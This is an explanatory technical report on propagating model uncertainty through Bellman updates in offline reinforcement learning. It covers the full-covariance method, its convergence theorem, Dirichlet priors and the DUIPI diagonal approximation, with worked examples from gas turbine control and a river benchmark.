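# Propagating model uncertainty through Bellman updates to choose cautious policies from fixed data

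## Planning with a model estimated from limited data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a learner repeatedly observes the state of a system, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward as the system moves to a new state. The learner's aim is to find a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible in the long run. In batch reinforcement learning, also called offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. A common approach is to estimate a model of the system from the data and then compute the best rule for that model. But the estimates contain errors, so this rule can do badly in the real system. Since 2008, one family of methods has addressed this problem by also computing how uncertain each action's estimated value is, and steering away from actions whose high estimated value is based on little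 data.

### States, actions and Q-values

Such a system is usually described as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s,a,s′) for each transition. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Position alone is therefore not a sufficient state for an object moving along a line, because its next position also depends on its velocity.

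A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action in every state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards they bring, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead counts γ to the power t times its size. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Q-values satisfy a recursion that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, and turning it into an instruction gives the Bellman update:

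Q(s,a) ← Σ P(s′|s,a) · [R(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)], with the sum running over all successor states s′.

V(s′), the value of the successor state, is the Q-value of the action the policy takes there when evaluating a fixed policy, and the highest Q-value available there when looking for the best policy. If γ is below 1, repeating the update for all state-action pairs converges on the correct Q-values from any starting guess.

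Hans's doctoral thesis, *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control* (2014), gives a three-state example that can be worked by hand. In state 1, action 1 stays put and gives a reward of 0.1, while action 2 gives no reward and leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. In states 2 and 3, action 2 returns to state 1 with no reward. There, action 1 either gives a reward of 2 and moves to the other of these two states, or gives a reward of −2.1 and stays, each with probability 0.5.

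With γ = 0.95, staying in state 1 forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, and returning there from state 2 or 3 is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The Bellman update then gives the gamble in state 2 a Q-value of 0.5 × (2 + 0.95 × 1.9) + 0.5 × (−2.1 + 0.95 × 1.9) = 1.755, where the first term is the good outcome and the second is the bad one. This is less than 1.9, so the best policy declines the gamble, returns to state 1 and collects 0.1 per step.

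### The model of observed frequencies

This calculation used the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The learner instead has a list of recorded transitions, each with a state, an action, the reward and the successor state. An existing controller or human operator produced them by following some rule, called the baseline policy. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich et al., 2022) gives gas turbine control as a case where learning from such records is often the only option, because trying out actions on the plant could be unsafe and a simulator may not exist. A new policy should perform at least as well as the baseline, but this is hard to check without trial runs.

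The simplest estimated model uses observed frequencies. Let the visit count N(s,a) be the number of times the state-action pair (s,a) occurs in the dataset, and let N(s,a,s′) be the number of those occurrences that led to s′. The estimated transition probability is N(s,a,s′)/N(s,a), and the estimated reward is the average of the recorded rewards. The Bellman update is then run as if these estimates were exact.

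Hans supplies thirteen invented observations for the three-state example. The resulting frequencies happen to match the true probabilities except for the gamble in state 3, which succeeded in three of its four trials, so its estimated probability of success is 0.75 instead of 0.5. A fair coin would give at least three successes in four tosses with probability 5/16. The gamble's estimated average reward is 0.975, while the true average is −0.05. Planning with γ = 0.95 then yields a policy that leaves state 1 and gambles at every opportunity. From state 1, this policy is worth 6.9 in the estimated model but −0.95 in the real system, where staying put is worth 2.

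One wrong probability in the model was enough to cause this, even though it was for the state-action pair with the most visits in the data.

### Model uncertainty and the environment's own randomness

The gamble involves two kinds of uncertainty. Its outcome is random, even to someone who knows every probability exactly, and the learner does not know the probabilities. The methods in question try to measure only the second kind, called model uncertainty, which is also the only kind that more data reduce. *Uncertainty Propagation for Quality Assurance in Reinforcement Learning* (Schneegass, Udluft and Martinetz, 2008) distinguishes the risk of a poor result in a single run, which comes from the environment's randomness, from uncertainty about which of a set of possible decision processes is the real one.

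Randomness in the environment and uncertainty about the model are connected, because a more random environment takes longer to learn. If the learner knows beforehand that a transition is deterministic, one observation is enough to learn it. If the transition is a coin toss with unknown odds, the estimated probability after N tosses has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/N), where p is the true probability. For a fair coin, that is 0.25 after four tosses and 0.025 after four hundred. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as much data, and it never reaches zero.

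The standard variance formula for the frequency model is P̂(1−P̂)/(N(s,a)−1), where P̂ is the estimated probability. Hans and Udluft (2009), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation for Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, point out that when a transition occurs twice in two tries, P̂ is 1 and the variance is zero. Two identical outcomes don't justify that certainty unless the transition is already known to be deterministic. They recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief and keeps some uncertainty in such cases.

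Hans's example shows how large model uncertainty can be. Using a prior of that sort, he drew 1,000 models that were plausible given the thirteen observations and evaluated the gambling policy in each. From state 1, leaving had an average Q-value of 1.23 with a standard deviation of 5.71, and staying had an average of 1.21 with a standard deviation of 5.28. A planner that compares only the averages will leave state 1 because of the 0.02 difference, even though that difference is tiny relative to the standard deviations.

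### Why the highest estimate is too high

A planner that takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that action's value, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is upward. If the planner took actions at random, the overestimates and underestimates would cancel.

Suppose a machine has two settings, each of which produces either a good part (reward 1) or a bad one (reward 0). Setting A works with probability 0.6 and occurs 300 times in the dataset. Setting B works with probability 0.5 and occurs 3 times. The estimate for A will be close to 0.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The estimate for B can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and in half of all datasets it is 2/3 or 1. In nearly all of those, the planner chooses B, with an average estimated success rate of 0.75 and a true rate of 0.5. Over all datasets, the chosen setting has an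 average estimated rate of 0.675 and an average true rate of 0.55, whereas always choosing A would give 0.6. If both settings occurred 300 times, the planner would choose B in fewer than one dataset in a hundred.

Taking the maximum introduces the bias, even though neither estimate is biased on its own. For any set of noisy estimates Xₐ, one for each action a, the expected maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expectations: E[maxₐ Xₐ] ≥ maxₐ E[Xₐ]. This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the same argument for general data-driven optimisation and calls the effect the "optimizer's curse", a name that goes back to Smith and Winkler in 2006. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a choice between stopping, which gives a reward of 0, and moving on to a state with many actions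 whose rewards scatter around −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. If there are ten such actions and the learner has tried each once, the best recorded reward will be about 1.4 on average, so moving on looks better than stopping.

The problem gets worse with more options, particularly if the data cover them unevenly. With ten settings like B, the chance that at least one of them shows three successes in three tries is 74%. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives an extreme example with one state and 1,000 actions, where a planner that picks the action with the highest observed average almost never finds the best one. The paper acknowledges that the example is contrived but argues that ordinary problems resemble it. Choosing a policy for many states is like choosing one action from a list that grows exponentially with the number of states. A hundred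 states with five actions each allow 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, roughly 8 × 10⁶⁹.

With many states, the overestimation also gets worse for a second reason. Every Bellman update takes a maximum, and an inflated value in one state raises the values of all states that lead to it. In this way, an overestimate of about 1 in the average reward of the gamble in state 3 grew into an overestimate of almost 8 in the value of state 1.

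Real datasets can also lead to this error. Operators keep a plant where it runs well, so most records come from that region and only a few come from the edges of the usual range. Schneegass and his co-authors observe that most of these border states are bad on average but occasionally produce a high reward by luck. If the border is large enough, the data are bound to include a few of these lucky rewards, and the border tends to grow with the number of state dimensions. They call this the border phenomenon.

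These problems persist with larger datasets. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) argues that they are worst with medium-sized datasets, which are large enough for a model to look accurate and well calibrated on average but too small to check a new policy directly against the records. The paper treats policy optimisation as an adversarial search that finds the model's remaining errors, especially where observations are rare. It concludes that the model should not be used to evaluate the policy at all. The methods in the rest of this report do use the model for this, but they adjust its estimates to account for its uncertainty.

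### Caution as a remedy

This work began in industrial control, with gas turbines. Schneegass and Udluft worked at Siemens in Munich, and Martinetz at the University of Lübeck. A turbine has to deliver a set power output while keeping emissions and combustion vibrations low, and one way to do this is to adjust how the fuel is divided among different flows at each burner. Operators traditionally choose these settings from tables and experience. A learned policy can take more conditions into account and adapt as the machine wears. But Hans notes that every observation of a real plant takes time and disturbs its operation, and that running a policy on the turbine to test it can be very expensive. A method that is excellent on average but occasionally produces a terrible policy is therefore of little use there.

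All versions of the remedy compute a variance for each Q-value that reflects model uncertainty. They then choose actions by the lower confidence value Q − ξσQ, where σQ is the standard deviation (the square root of that variance) and ξ is a number the user sets. For the machine with two settings, if ξ = 1 and B succeeded in two of its three trials, the frequency formula gives B a standard deviation of 0.33 and a lower confidence value of 0.33. A's lower confidence value is about 0.57, so the planner correctly picks A. If B succeeded in all three trials, the formula gives a variance of zero and the planner still wrongly picks B. The wrong choice therefore occurs in one dataset out of eight, compared with about half without the subtraction.

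Caution can also make a planner miss a good action. In the same example, if B's true success rate is 0.9, a planner that takes the highest average misses B in about 3% of datasets, while the cautious one misses it in 27%. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves for one-state problems that, in the worst case, no method can bring the expected shortfall from the best action below a constant times 1/√n, where n is the visit count of the least-tried action. The paper also finds that the field lacks a well-defined criterion of optimality for choosing between algorithms. The case for caution therefore depends on why the rarely tried actions were rarely tried. Subtracting a multiple of σQ will mostly rule out overestimated actions if the baseline policy avoided them for good reason, as is assumed in the border phenomenon, but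 it will also rule out real improvements if the operators merely never got round to trying them.

With a single state, σQ can be computed from the visit count and the recorded rewards. When actions lead to further states, the uncertainty of a Q-value also includes the uncertainty of the values of those states, so the variance needs its own recursion alongside the Bellman update.

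## How variances pass through the Bellman update

### The rule for a single calculation

If a result y is three times a measured quantity x, an error of 0.1 in x becomes an error of 0.3 in y, so y has three times the standard deviation of x and nine times the variance. If y depends on two measured quantities, y = ax₁ + bx₂, its variance is a²Var(x₁) + b²Var(x₂) + 2ab·Cov(x₁,x₂). The covariance is positive if the errors in x₁ and x₂ tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. When a and b are positive, errors of the same sign add up and errors of opposite signs partly cancel.

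For small errors, most calculations behave almost like sums in which each input is multiplied by a fixed factor, the derivative of the result with respect to that input. For example, if y = x₁x₂ with x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = 4, a small error in x₁ changes y by about 4 times that error, and a small error in x₂ changes y by about 0.75 times that error.

Uncertainty propagation does this for many results at once. The derivatives go into a matrix D, called the Jacobian, with one row for each result and one column for each input. The variances of the inputs go on the diagonal of a second matrix, Cov(x), and their covariances go off the diagonal. The covariance matrix of the results is then

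Cov(f) = D Cov(x) Dᵀ,

where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged. The rule is exact if f is linear. For other functions it is a first-order approximation, and a later section looks at how good that approximation is for Q-values.

### The Bellman update as a function of Q, P and R

Schneegass and colleagues apply the rule to every Bellman update. They treat the update as a function that takes the Q-values from the previous round, the estimated transition probabilities P, and the estimated rewards R, and returns the new Q-values along with P and R unchanged.

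Carrying P and R along looks redundant, but the method needs it. The same estimates enter the calculation in every round. If the estimated reward of some action is too high, the first update makes the Q-value too high, and the second update then combines an inflated Q-value with the same inflated reward. The errors in Q and R have the same sign, so their variances alone do not determine the variance of the sum. The method therefore keeps one large covariance matrix C for Q, P and R together, and its Jacobian has this form:

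| | previous Q | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **new Q** | D_QQ | D_QP | D_QR |
| **P** | 0 | I | 0 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | I |

I is the identity matrix, which leaves P and R as they are. The other three blocks follow from differentiating Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)·[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]:

- D_QQ has the entries γ·π(a′|s′)·P(s′|s,a), where π(a′|s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a′ in state s′. An entry gives the change in Q(s,a) per unit of change in the previous Q(s′,a′).
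- D_QP has the entries R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′). If the estimated probability of reaching s′ is too high by a small amount, Q(s,a) changes by that amount times what reaching s′ is worth.
- D_QR has the entries P(s′|s,a), because a reward counts only as often as its transition happens.

An error in the transition estimates or rewards of one state-action pair directly affects only that pair's Q-value, so most entries of D_QP and D_QR are zero.

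The gamble in state 3 of Hans's example, which succeeded in three of four recorded trials, illustrates these blocks. Suppose the policy afterwards returns to state 1 and stays there, and only the odds of the gamble are uncertain. A success brings a reward of 2 and leads to a state worth 1.9, so its entry in D_QP is 2 + 0.95 × 1.9 = 3.805. The entry for a failure is −2.1 + 0.95 × 1.9 = −0.295. By the frequency formula, the two estimated probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, each have a variance of 0.75 × 0.25/3 = 0.0625. Their covariance is −0.0625 because they sum to 1. The rule then gives the Q-value a variance of 0.0625 × (3.805 + 0.295)² = 1.05, or a standard deviation of 1.025. The estimated Q-value of 2.78 is exactly one standard deviation above the true value of 1.755.

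The same calculation applies to any state-action pair with n visits. Uncertainty in the transition estimates contributes the variance of R + γV across the estimated successors, divided by n − 1. If R + γV is the same for every successor, this contribution is zero, however uncertain the transition probabilities are.

The full recursion starts from a matrix C in which every entry that involves Q is zero, since the starting values are arbitrary numbers and not estimates. The remaining entries are Cov(P), Cov(R) and Cov(P,R), which the user supplies. Each round then performs an ordinary Bellman update and, alongside it, the update

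C := D C Dᵀ.

When the iteration ends, the variances of the Q-values are on the diagonal of the Q part of C, and σQ(s,a) is the square root of the entry for (s,a).

### A state that returns to itself

The simplest example has one state and one action, which always leads back to that state. The learner knows this, so only the mean reward r is uncertain. Its estimate has standard deviation σr.

The update is Q := r + γQ, so D_QQ is γ and D_QR is 1. Two entries of C change from round to round: the variance v of the Q-value and the covariance c between the Q-value and the reward estimate. Multiplying out D C Dᵀ gives

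v := γ²v + 2γc + σr² and c := γc + σr².

With γ = 0.95 and both entries starting at zero, the first round gives v = c = σr². The second gives c = 1.95σr² and v = (0.9025 + 1.9 + 1)σr² = 3.8025σr² = (1.95σr)². After m rounds, the standard deviation of the Q-value is σr(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ), which is 8.0σr after ten rounds and 19.9σr after a hundred. It converges to σr/(1 − γ) = 20σr.

One can check this result without recursion. The value of the state is r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ) = 20r. Because this is a fixed multiple of the estimated reward, its standard deviation is exactly 20σr, and the first-order rule is exact here. The recursion gives the correct number only if it includes the term 2γc, which comes from the covariance between Q and R. The diagonal approximation drops this term.

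The factor of 20 is so large because an error in the estimated mean reward repeats at every future step. Independent fluctuations in the rewards partly cancel over time, so they add less to the spread. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, call the variance due to the environment's randomness the internal variance, and the variance due to model uncertainty the parametric variance. Suppose each reward in the one-state example has a standard deviation of 1 and the dataset contains 100 rewards. The estimated mean reward then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the value estimate has a standard deviation of 2.0. If the mean is known, the discounted sum of rewards in a single run has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²), or 3.2. With 10,000 recorded rewards, the parametric standard deviation falls to 0.2, and the internal one is still 3.2.

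### The fixed point and Theorem 1

For problems of any size, the recursion converges to a closed form that has the same structure as σr/(1 − γ). Let B be the covariance matrix of the errors that the estimates of P and R cause in a single Bellman update, which is what the blocks D_QP and D_QR give when applied to the input covariances. The covariance matrix of the Q-values at the fixed point is then

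Cov(Q) = (I − D_QQ)⁻¹ B ((I − D_QQ)⁻¹)ᵀ.

In the one-state example, B is σr² and (I − D_QQ)⁻¹ is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, which gives 400σr².

The matrix (I − D_QQ)⁻¹ is the sum I + D_QQ + D_QQ² + D_QQ³ + … Its entry for the pairs (s,a) and (s′,a′) is the expected number of times the policy takes a′ in s′ after starting with a in s, with later visits discounted. The formula therefore weights the error that each pair causes in one update by how often the policy visits that pair.

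This explains why one wrong probability caused such a large error in Hans's example. Under the gambling policy, the discounted number of visits to state 3 from state 1 is 7.7. In the estimated model, a success in state 3 is worth 3.3 more than a failure, so the value of state 1 changes by 7.7 × 3.3, or about 25, per unit of error in the success probability. The estimated probability has a standard deviation of 0.25 by the frequency formula, which contributes a standard deviation of about 6.4 to the value of state 1. The actual overestimate was 7.9, and Hans's sampled models, in which every probability was uncertain, gave a standard deviation of 5.7.

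Theorem 1 of the 2008 paper concerns the convergence of this procedure. For a finite Markov decision process with γ below 1 and any valid initial covariance matrix, Schneegass and colleagues prove that the combined iteration of Q and C has a unique fixed point "almost surely", whatever the starting Q-values. They claim this both for evaluating a fixed policy and for searching for the best one in the estimated model. Schneegass, Hans and Udluft, in *Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2010), write the proof out in more detail. It has three steps:

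1. The Q-values never depend on C, so they converge exactly as in ordinary planning.
2. The Jacobian D depends only on the Q-values, the policy, P and R. Once the Q-values settle, D settles too.
3. Multiplying the settled D by itself many times makes the block D_QQⁿ vanish, because each round shrinks old errors in Q by the factor γ. The blocks for P and R turn into (I − D_QQ)⁻¹D_QP and (I − D_QQ)⁻¹D_QR.

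The final covariance therefore depends only on Cov(P), Cov(R) and Cov(P,R), not on the uncertainty the user assigned to the starting Q-values.

The authors justify "almost surely" by noting that I − D_QQ has an inverse for all but finitely many matrices D_QQ. The caveat is unnecessary because the inverse exists for every γ below 1. Each row of D_QQ sums to γ, so the sum of the powers of D_QQ cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) states this bound for the same matrix.

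The second step of the proof has a more serious gap when the policy is not fixed. If two actions in a state have exactly the same value in the limit, the best action can keep switching from round to round while the Q-values converge, and D switches with it. *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dong and Lam, 2019) explains that if the optimal policy is not unique, the error of the estimated values need not follow a normal distribution even with unlimited data, because small changes in the model move the planner between optimal actions. The paper adds that the policy is very sensitive to estimation noise when two actions are nearly tied, so near-ties matter in practice even though exact ties are rare.

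Theorem 1 also does not cover the iteration the method is designed for, in which σQ influences the choice of action. In that iteration the policy depends on C, so the argument that Q converges independently no longer holds.

### What the fixed point measures

Theorem 1 establishes that the recursion converges, but its limit could still be wrong. For a fixed policy, a short calculation shows that the limit is correct up to the first-order approximation.

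Let ΔP and ΔR be small errors in the estimates, and let ΔQ be the resulting error in the Q-values. Both the true and the estimated Q-values satisfy the Bellman recursion, each with its own P and R. Subtracting one recursion from the other and leaving out products of two small errors gives

ΔQ = D_QQ ΔQ + D_QP ΔP + D_QR ΔR.

Solving for ΔQ gives ΔQ = (I − D_QQ)⁻¹(D_QP ΔP + D_QR ΔR), and the covariance matrix of this expression is the closed form above. Passing the variances through hundreds of updates therefore gives the same result as linearising the final answer once. The two agree because the covariances between Q, P and R account for every update using the same estimates.

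Statisticians have derived this variance in other ways, some of them earlier. Mannor and colleagues wrote the value of a fixed policy as a matrix inverse times the rewards and expanded the inverse in powers of ΔP, keeping terms up to second order. Their expansion also shows that the value computed from an unbiased model is biased. They argue that correcting this bias is hardly worthwhile, because the bias and the variance are roughly the same size and usually much smaller than 1, so the standard deviation is much larger than the bias. Their argument applies to a policy fixed in advance. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate causes a separate overestimation, which σQ does not include.

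Zhu and colleagues differentiated the Bellman recursion directly and proved that, as the data grow, the error of the estimated Q-values approaches a normal distribution. The covariance of that distribution has the same form, with (I − γP)⁻¹ on both sides of the one-step error. Their result also covers the optimal policy, provided it is unique. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) proves normal limits for the estimated values, Q-values and advantages of a fixed policy. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of the state. For learners who start from a prior belief instead of relying on frequencies alone, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a 2007 approximation by Mannor and co-authors of the mean and covariance of a fixed policy's value given the data.

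These results support using the covariance recursion to evaluate a policy, but each derivation either takes the covariances of P and R as given or assumes plenty of data for every state-action pair.

### The cost of keeping every covariance

An ordinary Bellman update over |S| states and |A| actions takes a number of operations proportional to |S|²|A|. Schneegass and colleagues estimate that the covariance update scales as (|S||A|)^2.376, where the exponent comes from the fastest matrix multiplication method known at the time. For 100 states and five actions, these formulas give roughly 2.6 million operations for the covariance update and 50,000 for the ordinary one. They consider the method impractical beyond a few hundred states.

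In the timings that Hans and Udluft report, computation time grows faster than the formula suggests. Their benchmark has a canoeist moving on a grid of river squares above a waterfall, with five actions in each square. On one core of a 2008-era desktop processor, computing a policy with the full covariance matrix took 5.6 seconds for 25 squares and about 1,100 seconds for 100. Four times as many states took almost 200 times as long, while the exponent of 2.376 would predict a factor of 27. For 400 squares, the method needed too much time and memory to be used.

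The complete matrix C takes a lot of memory because P and R are much larger than Q. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 Q-values but 50,000 transition probabilities and as many rewards, so C has about ten billion entries. Most of them are zero if each action leads to only a few successors, which is why Schneegass and colleagues could run the method on a gas turbine model with 1,296 states.

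For a fixed policy, the closed form avoids most of this work. If the estimates for different state-action pairs are independent, B is diagonal, and the only large operation left is inverting one matrix with a row for each pair. With 500 pairs, this takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer. Schneegass et al. iterate because their policy changes while the variances are still converging.

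They also extend the method to problems without a table of states. Their example is least-squares policy iteration, which approximates Q-values by a weighted sum of features of the state and action. The recorded successor-state features and rewards replace P and R, and the covariance of the weights follows from the same rule. They claim that the method converges if the regression step does not enlarge differences between value estimates. They left open how to choose a sensible covariance matrix for successor features when the state is continuous.

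### Variances from observed frequencies

The method turns input covariances into Q-value covariances, so its results can only be as good as Cov(P) and Cov(R). Schneegass and colleagues let the user choose any covariance matrix that reflects the user's beliefs, including one that links neighbouring states on the assumption that similar states behave similarly. In practice, they and their successors treat the estimates for different state-action pairs as independent.

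The simplest choice estimates transition probabilities by observed frequencies. As in the first section, a successor's estimated probability P after n visits then has variance P(1 − P)/(n − 1). The estimates P and P′ for two different successors have covariance −PP′/(n − 1). The variance of a transition's mean reward is the variance of its recorded rewards divided by one less than the number of times the transition occurred.

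These formulas fail when there are few visits. Identical outcomes give a variance of zero, as the first section noted, and a single visit gives zero divided by zero. Identical outcomes are common in small samples. For example, if an action has two possible outcomes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, two tries produce the same outcome 68% of the time. A larger ξ doesn't help, because any multiple of zero is zero.

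The formulas also assume that the n recorded transitions are independent draws from the same distribution. Mannor and colleagues could check how quickly estimates become more precise with more data, using over 160 million transactions from a mail-order company that had to choose which customers to send a catalogue. They summarised each customer's history as one of 64 states, split the customers into groups and compared the estimated profit across the groups. The standard deviation was 0.35 dollars with 0.66 million transactions per group, on a profit of 5.88 dollars per customer, and 0.16 dollars with 16.26 million per group. It fell by a factor of 2.2, whereas independent draws would have reduced it by a factor of about five. The paper does not explain the gap. A likely reason is that repeated purchases by one customer are related in ways that a 64-state summary doesn't capture. In such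 data, the frequency formula would give variances that are too small even with millions of records.

### Variances from a Dirichlet prior

To avoid variances of zero, the learner can start from a prior, a distribution over the possible transition probabilities before any data. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one parameter α for each possible successor, and this parameter works like a number of fictitious earlier observations. Updating it with data is simple: the learner adds each observed count N(s,a,s′) to the α of that successor. Let αd be the resulting number for one successor and A the total over all successors. Then

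mean = αd/A and variance = αd(A − αd)/(A²(A + 1)).

The result depends heavily on α. Hans and Udluft discuss three settings: α = 0, α = 1, and α = m/|S|, where m is the average number of successors the user expects a state-action pair to have. In a problem with 100 states, m = 4 gives α = 0.04.

| Estimate after two of two | Probability of the observed successor | Standard deviation | Probability left for the 99 other states |
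|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency formula | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| α = 1 | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.97 |
| α = 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

With α = 0, the estimate is the observed frequency and the variance is P(1 − P)/(n + 1). This is smaller than the frequency formula's variance, and it is still zero after two identical outcomes. Mannor and colleagues had already noted this near-equivalence. Setting α = 0 is reasonable only if the user knows the system is deterministic.

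With α = 1, every possible list of transition probabilities is equally plausible beforehand. For 100 states, this amounts to a strong claim that each action can lead almost anywhere. The prior acts like 100 fictitious observations, so two real ones count for little, and it takes 98 identical outcomes to raise the observed successor's estimated probability to one half. If the transition is deterministic, the true probability of 1 is 58 standard deviations above the estimate after two observations. A planner that subtracts a multiple of this standard deviation would therefore treat a badly wrong model as a well-known one.

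Hans and Udluft consider both of these settings unreasonable for most applications and recommend α = m/|S|. The fictitious observations then add up to m regardless of the number of states, and the estimated probability of the observed successor exceeds one half after four identical outcomes. After two such outcomes, the estimate is 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.18, which reflects real uncertainty. The estimate is still pessimistic if the transition is deterministic, since the true value of 1 is 3.7 standard deviations away. Setting m = 1 gives an estimate of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24, which is only 1.4 standard deviations below 1. The user's guess about m therefore matters a lot when there are few visits, although Hans and Udluft note that one could easily estimate m from the data.

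### State-action pairs that the data never contain

Many state-action pairs in a real dataset have no visits, because the baseline policy never took that action in that state. The statistical results above don't cover these pairs. Zhu and colleagues assume that data collection keeps returning to every pair, and their variance formula divides by each pair's share of the data, so the variance grows without limit as that share goes to zero. The frequency formula gives no estimate for an unvisited pair.

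A Dirichlet prior with positive α does give an estimate for an untried action, but it makes every state an equally likely successor, whether α is 1 or 0.04. The action's Q-value then includes the discounted average value of all states. This is hazardous because an action that no operator dared to take looks like a move to a typical state.

Valuing an untried action as if it led to an average state does no harm in a good state, where the recorded actions look better than average. In a poor state, the untried action can look better than the recorded ones. Suppose the values of the 100 states have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and every recorded action in some poor state leads for certain to a state worth 40. If we ignore the rewards and any uncertainty about the state values, then with γ = 0.95 the recorded actions are worth 38 and the untried one appears to be worth 47.5.

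The standard deviation should correct this, but it may be too small. For an untried pair, the Dirichlet formula sets the variance of the next state's value to the variance across all states, divided by one more than the total number of fictitious observations. For α = 1, the divisor is 101 and the Q-value of the untried action has a standard deviation of only 0.95, so its lower confidence value with ξ = 2 is 45.6. For α = 0.04, the divisor is 5, the standard deviation is 4.2, and the lower confidence value is 39.0. The planner takes the untried action in both cases. With ξ = 3, it would decline the action under the recommended prior (α = 0.04) but still take it under the flat prior (α = 1).

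Scholl and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared DUIPI, which uses the same Dirichlet estimates, with other cautious methods. The learned policy could choose state-action pairs that never occurred in the data, which they call highly dangerous where safety matters. They added a rule, separate from the variance calculation, that sets an action's probability to zero "if possible" when the state-action pair never occurs in the data. The exception is needed for states in which the data contain no action, since the policy has to do something there.

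The rule strongly and consistently improved results on both of their benchmarks, and they report results only for the version that includes it. The rule removes the most extreme case, but a pair with a single visit passes the check. With 100 states and α = 0.04, the one observed successor gets an estimated probability of 0.21, and the remaining 0.79 is spread over states the action has never reached.

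## The diagonal approximation and its independence assumptions

The full-covariance method becomes impractical beyond a few hundred states, and control problems often have far more. In 2009 Hans and Udluft proposed a less computationally demanding alternative, DUIPI, the "diagonal approximation of uncertainty incorporating policy iteration". It keeps only the variances, which are on the diagonal of the covariance matrix C, and sets every covariance to zero in every round.

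### The variance update

Without covariances, the rule Cov(f) = D Cov(x) Dᵀ becomes simple. To get the variance of a result, one squares its derivative with respect to each input, multiplies by that input's variance, and adds everything up. For the Bellman update this gives

σQ(s,a)² ← Σ [γP(s′|s,a)]² · σV(s′)² + Σ [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]² · σP(s′|s,a)² + Σ P(s′|s,a)² · σR(s,a,s′)²,

where each sum runs over all successor states s′, and σV, σP and σR are the standard deviations of the state values, estimated probabilities and estimated rewards.

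- The first term passes on the uncertainty that the successors' values had after the previous round.
- The second term adds the uncertainty of the transition probabilities, multiplied by the square of what reaching each successor is worth.
- The third term adds the uncertainty of the rewards.

The update also needs a value and a variance for each state. For a policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), these are V(s) = Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a) and σV(s)² = Σ π(a|s)²σQ(s,a)². If the policy always takes the same action in a state, they are that action's Q-value and variance.

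The planner runs this update alongside the ordinary Bellman update, usually starting with all Q-values and variances at zero. For a fixed policy, the variance update always converges because the weights on the old variances add up to at most γ².

The gamble in state 3 of Hans's example shows how DUIPI differs from the full-covariance method. The estimated probabilities of success and failure (0.75 and 0.25) each have a variance of 0.0625. A success is worth 3.805 and a failure −0.295. Only the probabilities are uncertain, so the first and third terms are zero, and the second is 0.0625 × (3.805² + 0.295²) = 0.91. DUIPI therefore gives the Q-value a standard deviation of 0.95, while the full-covariance method gives 1.025.

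Scholl and colleagues print this update with three mistakes. They leave out the square on R + γV in the second term and the square on P in the third, and they wrongly square the policy's probabilities in the formula for V(s′) inside the second term. For the gamble, their second term would be 0.0625 × (3.805 − 0.295) = 0.22. If all successors had negative values, the term would be negative, which is impossible for a variance. The misplaced square matters only if the policy mixes actions, but the error can then be large. A state with four equally likely actions, all worth 100, would be valued at 25. It is unclear from the printed equations whether the code for the paper's experiments has the same mistakes, so the 2009 equations are a safer starting point for implementing DUIPI.

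### Cost

DUIPI needs three sums over the successors for each state-action pair, so its cost per round grows as |S|²|A|, just like the cost of the ordinary Bellman update. Hans and Udluft measured how long each method took to compute a policy for the river benchmark, using one core of the same processor:

| River | States | Full-covariance method | DUIPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 5.61 s | 0.002 s |
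| 10 × 10 | 100 | about 1,100 s | 0.034 s |
| 20 × 20 | 400 | not run | 1.61 s |

With 100 states, DUIPI was about 32,000 times faster. Its running time grew by a factor of 17 from the small river to the medium one, close to the predicted 16. It grew by a factor of 47 from the medium river to the large one, which the paper does not explain.

DUIPI also saves memory. With 100 states and five actions, it stores about 100,000 variances instead of the ten billion entries of C. In their 2010 conference paper *Uncertainty Propagation for Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Hans and Udluft give |S|⁵|A|³ as an upper bound for the memory of the full method. This bound is loose, since the number of entries in C grows only as |S|⁴|A|².

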